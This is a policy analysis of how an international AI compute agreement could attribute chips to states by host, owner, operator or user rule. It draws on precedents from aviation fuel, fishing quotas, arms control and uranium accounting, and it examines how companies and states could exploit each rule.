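Another concern was that airlines could avoid a country's count by shifting emissions elsewhere. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* describes "tankering", in which an airline loads extra fuel where it is cheap and burns it on a later flight. If emissions counted where the fuel was sold, tankering would add them to the total of the country with cheaper fuel. If they counted by the airline's nationality, the airline could register in another country.

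The agency also reports that a December 2002 survey of EU governments found little agreement. For aviation, the European Commission's first choice was to assign emissions to the state where the fuel was sold, while Spain's was to assign them to the airline's home state. Austria preferred to assign them to companies, each with its own limit, and leave them out of every state's total. Four of the six governments that answered gave no ranking.

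The parties also disagreed about who should have duties. According to CE Delft, a Dutch research consultancy, the deadlock arose mainly because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, treats all ships equally, whereas the climate treaty gives states different duties. Under Kyoto, only developed countries had limits. The Danish agency found that if emissions had been assigned to the countries where airlines bought their fuel, more than a third of international aviation emissions would have gone to countries without limits.

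Option 1 was already the practice and remained so. The parties carried the exclusion over into the Kyoto Protocol (UNFCCC, 2005). Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, states also calculate these emissions but leave them out of their national totals (UNFCCC, *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*). The parties have returned to the subject at session after session (UNFCCC, *Chronological development under the SBSTA*), and in June 2026 they postponed it again (UNFCCC, 2026).

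Governments have tried to avoid the problem by regulating ships directly through the IMO. Its draft Net-Zero Framework would set a fuel standard and a price on emissions for international shipping without assigning any ship's emissions to a state. In this respect it resembles the limit on each training run in Scher and colleagues' draft. On 4 December 2026 the IMO's members put off adopting the framework for the second time, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia are among the countries opposing a mandatory carbon price. Members will negotiate a new text in April, and under the current outline the first compliance period would start in 2030.

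Unlike bunker fuel, chips are nearly always used within some state's territory, so a rule that counted them towards the host state's allowance would miss very few. Bunker fuel was also a small enough share of world emissions that governments could leave it out and still limit most of the rest. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the data centres American companies operate abroad make up about 22% of world capacity. An agreement that left those out would exempt a much larger share, and developers would have a strong incentive to move their computing to the exempt data centres.

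### Company reports: share or control

Companies that report their own emissions face a choice much like the one between an owner rule and an operator rule. Most follow the Corporate Standard of the GHG Protocol, a body that writes accounting rules for greenhouse gases. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026) explains that a company may count either its equity share of each operation's emissions or the emissions from operations it controls. If it chooses control, it must define control as either financial or operational. It must then use the same approach at every level of the organisation.

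Suppose a power station emits 100,000 tonnes a year. One company holds 40% of the shares and has financial control, and another holds the other 60%. Under the financial control approach, the controlling company reports all 100,000 tonnes despite its minority stake, as Deloitte's *Control Approach* explains. If the second company uses the equity share approach, it reports 60,000 tonnes, and the two reports add up to 160,000. Companies can accept this double counting because their reports do not use up a shared limit. States with allowances would need to avoid it, so they could not each choose their own approach.

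The GHG Protocol is now reconsidering the choice. In January 2025, a majority of one of its working groups favoured dropping the equity share approach, according to the group's minutes (GHG Protocol, 2025). A majority also wanted to keep operational control, and everyone accepted a revised form of financial control. In November the group's agenda still included whether to keep all three approaches or require a single one, and a December GHG Protocol update describes the drafts as subject to change. The January vote was only indicative, but it suggests that accountants with long experience of both methods find control more useful than shareholdings for deciding who is responsible for an operation.

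The standard leaves a wider gap between companies than between states. Two partners can agree privately on which of them reports a joint power station, but two governments with allowances would each gain if the campus counted against the other's allowance.

### Tanks stationed abroad

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It set equal limits for two groups of states, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. American tanks in West Germany counted towards NATO's total, so for that limit it did not matter whether they were American or German.

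After the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, limits for each bloc no longer suited Europe. In 1999 the parties signed an adaptation that gave each state a national ceiling, according to the White House (1999). This ceiling covered the state's own equipment anywhere in the treaty area. States with territory in the area would also have a territorial ceiling, which covered tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on their soil, including those of foreign armies. The United States has no territory in the area, so it had only a national ceiling.

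Suppose Germany had 2,000 tanks of its own at home and hosted another 300 from the United States. The American tanks would count towards the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. Germany's national total would be 2,000 and its territorial total would be 2,300. The treaty set a separate limit for each total, so no tank would count twice towards the same limit.

National ceilings limited the size of armies, while territorial ceilings replaced the zones that the original treaty had used to stop any army from massing weapons for a surprise attack, as the Arms Control Association explains. Foreign forces needed the host's explicit consent in advance, and that consent had to remain in effect, according to the adapted treaty's text, published by the OSCE. This gave the host some protection against foreign forces using up its territorial ceiling.

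States could transfer their entitlements. Russia gave Kazakhstan, which had none, the right to hold 385 weapons. Some states also received new limits well above what they already had. At the start of 1999, the United States had 3,465 weapons of the limited types in the area, far below its new limits, and other NATO members were in a similar position. Such limits are easier to accept, but they restrain states less.

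The parties checked each other's declarations through on-site inspections, including challenge inspections, and watched surplus weapons being destroyed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They could also monitor compliance by satellite, and the treaty banned concealment that would interfere with this, according to NTI, an American research organisation. A joint consultative group handled disputes about compliance. The White House credited the original treaty's reporting and inspections with "unprecedented transparency", although the United States, as a signatory, had reason to praise them.

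The adaptation never entered into force. Russia's parliament ratified it and called on the other parties to do the same, according to a statement in the Dutch Treaty Database. NATO's members refused, mainly because Russia still had troops in Georgia and Moldova without those governments' consent, not because the counting was too difficult. Russia left the 1990 treaty in November 2023. The United States and many of its allies suspended their participation in 2023 and 2024, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Inspectors therefore never had to apply national and territorial ceilings together, and the 1999 text shows only that 30 governments could agree on them on paper.

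An army normally owns, operates and uses its own tanks, so the treaty did not need to specify which of those roles determined a tank's nationality, but an agreement on compute would need to do so for chips. Tanks also need a crew present, whereas a developer in California can use chips in Abu Dhabi without sending anyone there.

### Spanish boats on the British register

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, limited catches of many fish stocks and gave each member state a quota. A catch counted against the quota of the state where the boat was registered. In the 1980s Spanish companies used this rule to fish from British quotas, which British critics called "quota hopping". Some companies moved Spanish boats to the British register, and others bought boats already on it. They landed most of the fish in Spain.

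The rule was easy to apply, because an inspector needed only the boat's registration and its catch. But a company could change a boat's registration without changing its owners, crew or customers.

After weaker measures had largely failed, the British government passed the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which created a new register for fishing boats and required their owners to meet conditions on nationality, residence and domicile. Factortame Ltd and other companies, with 95 boats between them, challenged the Act. The European Commission also took the British government to court over the nationality conditions, as the companion judgment from the European Court of Justice records.

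The companies won on the main point in July 1991, when the European Court of Justice held in *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame Ltd* that the owners' nationality, residence and domicile could not be conditions of registration. Such conditions conflicted with the right of Community citizens and companies to set up business in another member state. In a 1998 judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, the Court of Appeal described the British rules as discrimination against citizens of other member states.

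But the court did allow a state to require that a boat be managed, and its operations directed and controlled, from within that state. This condition, which is relevant to data centres, is close to an operator rule. The British government could not use an owner rule to decide who belonged on its register, but it could use this condition to exclude a boat run entirely from Spain. A Spanish-owned boat run from an office in Cornwall would meet the condition.

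British ministers had promised in June 1990 to keep enforcing the conditions on these boats "vigorously", according to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament. By March 1996 the government had amended the law to comply with the judgments but was still answering questions about how it would deal with quota hopping (Hansard, 1996).

A rule that assigned chips to the state where their owner was registered would have the same weakness as the British register. Testing who really owned the company would help, but it might conflict with trade or investment treaties that forbid states from treating foreign-owned companies differently. Negotiators would need to check for such conflicts before choosing a rule based on ownership.

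The comparison is limited because the Community had a common market and a court whose rulings bound its members, while the UAE and the United States share neither. The British were also complaining that Spanish boats took fish from a fixed stock, which left less for British boats. Compute has no such natural limit, but an allowance would create one. Under a host rule, Emirati universities could then complain about American tenants much as British fishermen complained about Spanish boats.

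### Chartered tuna boats

A boat can also fish for another country without changing its registration. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members. When one country charters, or hires, a boat from another, ICCAT (2013) requires the catch to count against the quota of the party hiring the boat. It permits charters mainly as a first step for countries that are developing a fishing fleet.

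Suppose a Namibian company charters a Japanese boat, which catches 400 tonnes of tuna. All 400 tonnes count against Namibia's quota. Before the boat can fish, several things must happen:

1. Namibia gives ICCAT the names of the boat and its owner, the species and quota involved, and the length of the charter.
2. Japan separately notifies ICCAT that it consents and that it will follow ICCAT's conservation measures.
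3. Namibia issues the boat a fishing licence.
4. ICCAT's executive secretary sends the information to all the parties.

During the charter, the boat must carry a tracking system, and observers must cover at least 10% of its fishing effort. The boat must normally land its catch in Namibia's ports or under Namibia's direct supervision. Both states must tell ICCAT when the charter ends, and Namibia must report the year's catches by the end of the following July.

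The rule also bars a boat from fishing under two charters at once. "To the extent possible", the boat also may not use its flag state's quota during a charter, though that phrase leaves some room for argument. Under a stricter EU version, *Control and Inspection Measures Applicable in Zone 1* (2004), the flag state must ensure that the boat has no permission to fish that state's quota during the charter, and must record the boat's catches separately from those of its other boats.

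ICCAT adopted the rule, which replaced a 2002 text, in 2013 because it feared that unregulated charters could seriously undermine its conservation measures. The checks are still weak in one respect: observers cover only a tenth of the fishing effort, so much of the count depends on the boat's own reports and what officials see at the port.

This is the closest of the older rules to a user rule for compute. The flag state corresponds roughly to the operator's home state, and the chartering state to the user's. Requiring both to notify ICCAT makes it hard for either to claim later that it thought the other was counting the catch. The rule excludes "bareboat" charters, in which the customer hires a boat without its crew and runs it. The nearest equivalent in computing would be a customer that leased a whole data centre and took over administrative control of its machines from the cloud company.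 That customer would be the operator as well as the user.

The comparison fails because data centres have more customers, who change faster. A tuna boat has one charterer at a time, probably for months, and officials can weigh its catch when it is landed. A data centre can have hundreds of tenants at once, some renting by the second, and nobody can measure a computation after it has finished. Two government notices per charter are manageable, and would be for OpenAI's lease of a whole building, but not for every small customer of a public cloud. ICCAT's test of who the user is would also be weak for computing, because the chartering company needs only to be legally established in the chartering state. A Chinese developer could meet a similar test by setting up a company in Dubai.

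### Uranium with several obligations

Australia sells uranium only under agreements that restrict its use to peaceful purposes. Other suppliers, including Canada and the United States, set similar conditions. The industry calls the material "obligated" to the supplier, and the supplier's conditions still apply when the material moves to another country.

Plants mix uranium from different mines when they convert and enrich it, and cannot separate it by origin afterwards. So Australia applies its conditions to a quantity equal to what it exported, as *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, explains. If a plant mixes 30 tonnes of uranium under these conditions with 70 tonnes of other uranium of the same kind, the conditions apply to 30% of the product. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a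 bank, whose customers expect to withdraw the amount they deposited but not the same notes.

Uranium can also carry obligations to more than one state at once, according to DFAT's *Bilateral Safeguards*. For example, if an American plant enriches Australian uranium, both states may attach conditions to the product. Ten tonnes of that product would then appear in full in two sets of accounts. The two entries don't conflict, because each set records how much material is subject to one state's conditions, and neither counts against an allowance.

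The checking relies mostly on bookkeeping. In the United States, officials give each supplier a code. *Foreign Obligations* (Martyn, 2013) explains that the quantity under that code rises when a company receives obligated material and falls when the company ships it. The government then sends its partners annual reports. *Obligations Accounting* (Hembree and Myers, 2013), a set of training slides for companies, covers common reporting problems, so the records evidently need some correcting. Separately, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies its own safeguards to all nuclear material in Australia, regardless of which suppliers have placed conditions on it.

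Companies can exchange the obligations on two batches of uranium without moving either batch. Suppose a German company has ten tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium and a Japanese company has ten tonnes of the same kind with no obligation. If the governments agree, the obligation can pass to the batch in Japan, and the German company's uranium is no longer subject to Australia's conditions. One ordinary reason for such swaps is to avoid having fuel under several agreements at once, according to a report by the World Nuclear Association (2015), an industry body. The batches must be comparable, and in Britain the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero sets the standards for this with the nuclear regulator. The US Department of Energy has procedures for reporting and verifying exchanges.

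In 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom, the European nuclear authority, and the German company Nukem had used "flag swaps" to get round Australia's conditions on its nuclear material. Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*, from a Senate committee's inquiry, notes that critics have often cited the incident as evidence of weak safeguards. By then Australia considered international exchanges case by case, and it had not yet approved any involving its own material. OSTI's *Exchange of Notes constituting an Agreement* records that, from December 1991, Australia's agreement with the United States covers material brought under it through an exchange, if both governments consent. A company can thus move a condition to a place where it matters less, even when the totals in the accounts are accurate.

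Chips do not need this treatment, because each has a serial number and they don't mix. Computation is more like uranium, because an operator can move a customer's job from one machine to another, and an hour on one H100 is equivalent to an hour on another. A verifier applying a user rule to a limit on use could therefore count each state's total in H100-equivalent hours without recording which chips ran the jobs.

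Uranium obligations also resemble the American conditions on chips in the Gulf. Australia has conditions on uranium in a Japanese reactor but does not have to count it as part of its own stock. Likewise, the American conditions give the United States power over the chips but do not determine whose allowance the chips should use up.

### The rule behind each agreement

| Agreement | What it counts | Whose total | Nearest rule for compute |
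|---|---|---|---|
| National emissions inventories | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | The state where the emissions occur | Host |
| Bunker fuel under the climate treaties | The same | No state's | None |
| Corporate Standard | The same | The shareholder or the company in control | Owner or operator |
| 1999 adaptation of the European forces treaty (never in force) | Weapons | The army's state and the territorial state, under separate ceilings | Host, combined with the other three |
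| European Community fishing quotas | Tonnes of fish | The state of registration | Owner, judged by registration alone; the court allowed an operator condition |
| ICCAT charters | Tonnes of fish | The chartering state | User |
| Nuclear material obligations | Quantities of material | Every supplier with conditions on it | None of the four; IAEA safeguards follow a host rule |

The host rule has the longest working record of these rules, and it worked best for assets that did not move. There is less evidence for a user rule. ICCAT could count a chartered boat's catch against the user because the boat has only one user, and states negotiating over ships' emissions rejected the nearest equivalent at the first opportunity. None of these agreements shows that a user rule can work with hundreds of tenants.

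ICCAT also separated counting the catch from enforcing the rules. The catch counts against the chartering state's quota, but the flag state must still control the boat and make sure it follows the conservation rules. The climate treaties have no such arrangement for bunker fuel. Since the emissions are in no state's total, no national target obliges a state to reduce them.

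## How companies and states could exploit the choice of rule

Spanish companies gained access to British fish quotas by moving boats to the British register, while the owners, crews and customers stayed the same. Cloud companies could similarly gain access to another state's compute allowance through a sale, a lease or a new subsidiary. How companies would respond to compute allowances can only be inferred, but US export controls offer some evidence. They also depend on where a chip is and who owns or uses it, and companies have found ways round them.

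The invented campus in the UAE shows how much computing power each move could shift. An American cloud company owns 150,000 of its 250,000 H100-equivalents, and an Emirati company owns the other 100,000. The American company operates them all. American customers use 200,000 and Emirati customers use 50,000.

### Selling the chips and leasing them back

Under an owner rule, the American company could sell its 60,000 chips to an Abu Dhabi fund and lease them back the same day. The UAE's total would rise from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 250,000, and the US total would fall from 150,000 to zero. The chips would stay where they are, and the company would still control access to them and serve the same customers. The United States could then allow another 150,000 H100-equivalents at home. The UAE might agree if it had allowance to spare, since the fund would earn rent.

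The agreement could counter this by assigning chips according to control instead of legal title. It could treat the American company as the owner if the company leases the chips for most of their working life or can buy them back when the lease ends. Lawyers would then write leases that fall just short of the test. If "most" meant 75% of a five-year life, or 45 months, they would write a 44-month lease that the company expected to renew. The agreement would therefore also need a general clause letting the verifier disregard a sale whose main effect is to move chips from one allowance to another. Many countries have a similar clause in their tax law, but companies can't be sure in advance how the authorities will apply it.

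The agreement could also require approval before any large sale that would change a state's total. The verifier would have to approve the sale along with the two governments involved, or at least tell all the parties about it, because both governments might gain from the sale at the other parties' expense.

The duty to seek approval would have to follow the chips from one owner to the next. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access works this way. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers later transfers of chips even if their current holder took no part in the original export.

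### Minority stakes and the American 50% rule

If an agreement counted a company's chips against the allowance of its majority shareholder's state, an investor could sell just enough shares to lose its majority but keep control through board seats or a contract. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has faced a related problem with its Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. A listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

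BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties own 50% or more, individually or together. BIS modelled it on a long-standing US Treasury sanctions rule.

Kharon, which sells data for checking business partners, gives an example of how the percentages work. Listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns 50% of company D, they apply to D as well, because the calculation starts again at each level. Multiplying the stakes would have given A and B together only 25% of D.

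Suppose American investors own half of a holding company, which owns half of the Emirati company on the invented campus. The same method would make both companies American, and 100,000 H100-equivalents would count against the United States, although the investors would indirectly own only 25% of the Emirati company. If Emirati investors owned the other half of each company, both companies would also be Emirati, and the chips would count in full against both states. These results do not matter for a list of restricted companies, but an allowance agreement would need a threshold above 50% and another test for companies with no majority owner.

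The Affiliates Rule also covers ownership but not control. A listed company that held 49% of another firm's shares and most of its board seats would not trigger the rule automatically. BIS would treat the stake as a warning sign, and an exporter that knew of it would have to find out the exact percentage or get a licence. An agreement could similarly put the burden of proof on the company. Until the company documented who controlled it, its chips could count in full against every state with a plausible claim. This deliberate double counting would give several governments a reason to demand the documents.

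The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks before the White House suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. Thompson Hine reports that the suspension covered companies from every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). For now, an unlisted subsidiary can again buy goods that its parent cannot, though Kharon warns that acting as a front for the parent would probably still be illegal.

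One government thus changed the status of companies worldwide, then reversed the change in a deal with a single country. An allowance agreement should put its ownership test in the treaty text, where no party could suspend it alone.

### A new headquarters or a local subsidiary

Under a rule based on the ultimate parent's headquarters, a company could change its nationality by moving that headquarters. A large American cloud company probably wouldn't, because all its chips, including those in Texas, would then count against another state's allowance, and the US government would object. Moving would be much easier for a small company that existed only to own or run the chips on one campus. G42 already has a commercial reason to become American by April 2027, since it needs to do so to keep its access to chips.

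The agreement could make such moves less useful by basing a company's nationality on several facts together, such as where its senior managers work, where its board meets and who holds most of the votes. It could also make a company keep its old nationality for, say, three years after a move. The old home state would then still have to answer for the chips of a company that had left, so it would need some continuing legal power over that company.

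Under an operator rule, the American company could try to change which state the campus counts toward by running it through an Abu Dhabi subsidiary. A test based on the operator's ultimate parent would prevent this. But the company could then give an Emirati partner 51% of the subsidiary and keep control through a service contract. The verifier should therefore ignore the shares and check which side can remove the other's administrators.

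### Renting through an intermediary

Companies could exploit a user rule by subletting chips. An intermediary registered in Dubai could rent 80,000 of the campus's chips, with the computing power of 200,000 H100s, and sublet them to the same American developers as before. If the count stopped at the first tenant, the UAE's total would rise from 50,000 H100-equivalents to 250,000. If the intermediary came from a state outside the agreement, the 200,000 would count towards no state's total.

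To prevent this, the agreement could require each intermediary to give the operator its customers' names, and could count any capacity with no named user against the operator's state.

Chinese companies have rented computing power to get round US export controls. The United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent. But BIS concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, calls this a workaround, and The Information's *Commerce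 Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department's new remote access rule would stop Chinese AI companies from doing it.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had relaxed its policy on direct sales to users in China and begun to consider applications case by case, but only for chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. The GB300, the kind of chip planned for Stargate UAE, is well above that limit, so a Chinese developer that wanted such chips would still have had a reason to rent them abroad.

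Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November 2026 rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

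The rule closes the gap by also testing who the user is. It covers "direct or indirect" access, so it would still apply to a Chinese customer who used a data centre through an intermediary in Dubai. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to get chips. This gives the host government a reason to check its data centres' tenants, even though the restriction is aimed at the user.

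The threshold of about 760 H100s still leaves a gap because it applies separately to each data centre or linked group. A Chinese company could apparently rent 750 H100-equivalents at each of 20 unlinked sites, for a total of 15,000. An allowance agreement should add up each customer's computing across all sites. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows about the customers, so customers benefit from hiding their identity well.

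A data centre that breaks the BIS rule also risks losing its supply of American chips, whereas a treaty's verifier would have no chips to withhold. The rule might change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. An agreement could avoid such disputes by specifying how a new test applies to existing contracts.

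Companies could also try to get under a size limit by splitting ownership of the chips. If shell companies each owned six of the campus's chips, each company would have 15 H100-equivalents, just below the limit of 16 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft would still treat the campus as one cluster, because its definition covers chips in the same place, whoever owns them.

### Restructuring just before a counting date

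An annual count would encourage companies to make short-lived changes. The American company could sell its chips to the Abu Dhabi fund on 28 December and buy them back on 7 January. If the verifier counted only on 31 December, all 150,000 H100-equivalents would appear in the UAE's total for the year. If the verifier instead averaged daily counts over the year, the four days from 28 to 31 December would add only about 1,600. The verifier could also count on unannounced dates, or ignore any sale that the parties reversed within six months.

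The incentive would be the opposite when the parties first set the allowances. If each state's allowance depended on how much computing power it already had, the UAE would want as large a total as possible. The fund could buy the chips shortly before the baseline date and sell them back afterwards. The UAE would then have an allowance of 250,000 for the campus but use only 100,000 of it, while the US allowance would be 150,000 too small.

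To prevent this, negotiators could announce a baseline date that has already passed. BIS came close to this with its remote-access rule, which it made public on 16 November 2026 and put into effect three days later. A treaty would take months or years to come into force, giving companies much longer to rearrange their affairs.

The verifier would also need to respond quickly to unforeseen tricks. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change some limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. An allowance agreement could include a similar power to correct the attribution rule, but governments might not want an official to be able to add thousands of chips to their totals overnight.

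### When states use different rules

The largest errors could occur without any restructuring, if states applied different rules. Suppose the United States counted compute by host and the UAE counted it by user. The United States would declare none of the hypothetical campus, because it is abroad, and the UAE would declare only the 50,000 H100-equivalents that Emirati customers use. The other 200,000, which Americans use, would appear in neither total. If the two states swapped rules, the United States would declare those 200,000 and the UAE would declare all 250,000, so the 200,000 would be counted twice.

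The table gives the sum of the two declarations for every combination. The correct answer is always 250,000.

| US rule | UAE counts by host | UAE counts by owner | UAE counts by operator | UAE counts by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 250,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Owner | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Operator | 500,000 | 350,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| User | 450,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |

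If each government could choose the rule that gave it the smallest total for this campus, the United States would choose the host rule and the UAE would choose the operator rule, so no part of the campus would count towards either country's total.

A single rule with shared definitions is the best solution. If the parties couldn't agree on one, they could at least require each state to apply its chosen rule to every site, at home and abroad. The United States could not then count by host to leave out American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi while counting by owner to leave out Emirati-owned chips in Texas.

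Matching serial numbers across two states' lists would reveal chips counted twice, but not chips that both states had left out. The agreement could therefore require every state to list all the chips on its territory, including those it believes should count against another state. The verifier could then look for chips that no state had counted against its own allowance, and compare the lists with manufacturers' sales.

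### Renting a Gulf state's spare allowance

Even if everyone applied a host rule honestly, American developers could still expand beyond the US allowance. Suppose the UAE had an allowance of 1 million H100-equivalents and the invented campus was its only site. American developers with no room left under the US allowance could rent another 750,000 there. The US total would not change, even though American developers would then be using 950,000 of the UAE's 1 million.

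Whether this is a loophole depends on the agreement's purpose. If negotiators wanted to limit the world's total computing power, the developers would still be within the limit, although the UAE might otherwise have left much of its allowance unused. If negotiators wanted to keep a balance between American and Chinese developers, this would defeat that purpose.

Negotiators could limit how much of a host's allowance foreign users may take. If the limit were 25%, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, and Americans already used 200,000, they could rent only 50,000 more. But the verifier would have to know who the users were, and one of the main reasons for choosing a host rule is to avoid that. The parties could instead cancel any allowance a state left unused each year, though this might encourage the UAE to fill its allowance faster.

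A host outside the agreement would cause more trouble. Baker and colleagues warn that such a state could misuse its computing power or rent it to a party to the agreement. If Saudi Arabia did not join, a host rule would not count computing by American developers there, while the other three rules could still count it against the United States. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. That might work with Saudi Arabia as long as it depended on American chips.

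### Which rule each side would want

No government appears to have published a preferred attribution rule for a treaty, so the preferences below are inferences from where the chips are and what each government already does.

The United States would probably prefer a host rule for its own companies. It hosts about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing, but its companies own at least 78%, so a host rule would probably leave it with more room under a fixed allowance. It could also keep some control over American-run sites abroad, because Richardson and colleagues describe operators as legal "hooks" that let a government reach data centres in other countries. But its rule on remote access suggests that it would want a user rule for Chinese companies, and it would find it hard to ask for both rules in the same treaty.

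China would probably prefer an operator rule, because American companies run much more computing abroad than Chinese companies do, and the rule would count it against the United States. A Chinese developer that rented from an American cloud company in Malaysia would also draw on the US allowance. A user rule would suit China less well, because it would count what Chinese developers rent abroad against China. The difference would depend on the size of those rentals, for which there is no good public figure.

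The Gulf states' preferences would depend on the size of their allowances. If the UAE had a very small allowance, it would probably want an operator rule, under which the invented campus would use none of it, despite the risk that the United States would press the operator to turn Emirati customers away. If the UAE had a large allowance, it might prefer a host rule, because it could charge American developers for using it. Saudi Arabia's position would be similar, but it might want an exception for data centres run by foreign governments.

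American developers would probably also support a host rule, because they could seek spare allowance in any country willing to host them. Cloud companies might support it too, because an owner or operator rule would count all their foreign sites against the US allowance, and a user rule would require them to hand over customer records.

The United States, its companies and any Gulf state with a generous allowance could therefore support a host rule. China would have the strongest reason to refuse it unless the agreement also limited the compute American developers could rent abroad.

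### Charging the host and the user under separate ceilings

One way to meet that objection is to give every state two allowances, one for chips on its territory and one for computing power that its companies and agencies use anywhere. The 1999 adaptation of the European forces treaty had a similar pair of ceilings for tanks. The invented campus would appear once in each column:

| State | Counts against its host ceiling | Counts against its user ceiling |
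|---|---|---|
| UAE | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| United States | 0 | 200,000 |
| Total | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The lower of the two limits would apply to any expansion. If the UAE had room for another 300,000 H100-equivalents under its host ceiling and the United States had room for 100,000 under its user ceiling, American developers could add only 100,000 in the UAE. They could no longer use a Gulf state's spare allowance without also using their own country's. A sale and leaseback would not affect either ceiling.

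The host ceiling would also limit how many chips a state could seize if it left the agreement. Idle chips would count toward it even though they had no user. This combination deals with more of the avoidance moves than the other two.

The main drawback is that the verifier would have to check both the site and the customer records, and renting through intermediaries would still distort the user totals. Negotiators would also have to agree on two allowances for every state, and agreeing on one would already be hard.

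### A default rule with agreed transfers

A simpler combination would count every chip against the host unless two governments agreed otherwise. The UAE would start with all 250,000 H100-equivalents. It could then agree with the United States to transfer the 200,000 that American customers use, which would cut the UAE's total to 50,000 and raise the US total by 200,000 without changing the world total. Both governments would have to report the transfer, as they do when one country charters another's tuna boat, and the verifier would reject it if the two reports differed.

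This would make double counting unlikely without requiring the verifier to trace every customer. But either government could refuse a transfer, so the default would matter a lot. Under a host default, the UAE would have to persuade the United States to take the 200,000, and it might not push very hard because it depends on American chips. Under a user default, the United States would have to persuade the UAE to take them.

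States could also use transfers to buy allowance. The United States might pay Luxembourg to accept the 200,000 H100-equivalents, even though no Luxembourg company was involved in the campus. To rule out such trades, the parties could restrict transfers to states with a company that owns, operates or uses the chips. A minimum term of a year would prevent transfers made just for a counting date. The UAE would also need time to adjust when a transfer ended, because the 200,000 would return to its total at once.

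### A tag naming every responsible state

The agreement could also give each chip a tag, a register entry under its serial number that names the states of its host, owner, operator and user. The tag would mark one of the four as the state whose allowance the chip uses up, and the others would have duties. For a typical American-owned chip on the hypothetical campus, the UAE would admit inspectors, and the United States would report any sale, have an account closed if necessary and stop a forbidden training run.

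The tags would show how many chips Emiratis both own and use, which separate national totals do not. The Emirati company owns 40,000 chips and Emirati customers use 20,000, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 20,000. The other parties would want to know how many such chips there were, because these are the ones the UAE could most easily keep running after a break with the United States, provided it found another operator.

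Tags would not settle which state's allowance a chip counts against, and they would soon be out of date if tenants changed every few hours. The host and owner entries could be updated only when someone reported a move or a sale, while the operator could report quarterly averages for users. If several customers shared a chip, its user entry would have to be a set of percentages.

Naming four states might also let each of them blame the others. Baker and colleagues raise this problem for cloud computing, where a verifier may not know whether the cloud company or its customer is responsible for a violation. They suggest requiring reports from cloud companies and host governments, which could probably detect a violation on their own machines or territory sooner than an international verifier. If the American cloud company promptly reported a customer's forbidden run, the customer and its home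 state would bear most of the blame. The operator's state would share the blame if the company knew about the run and did not report it.
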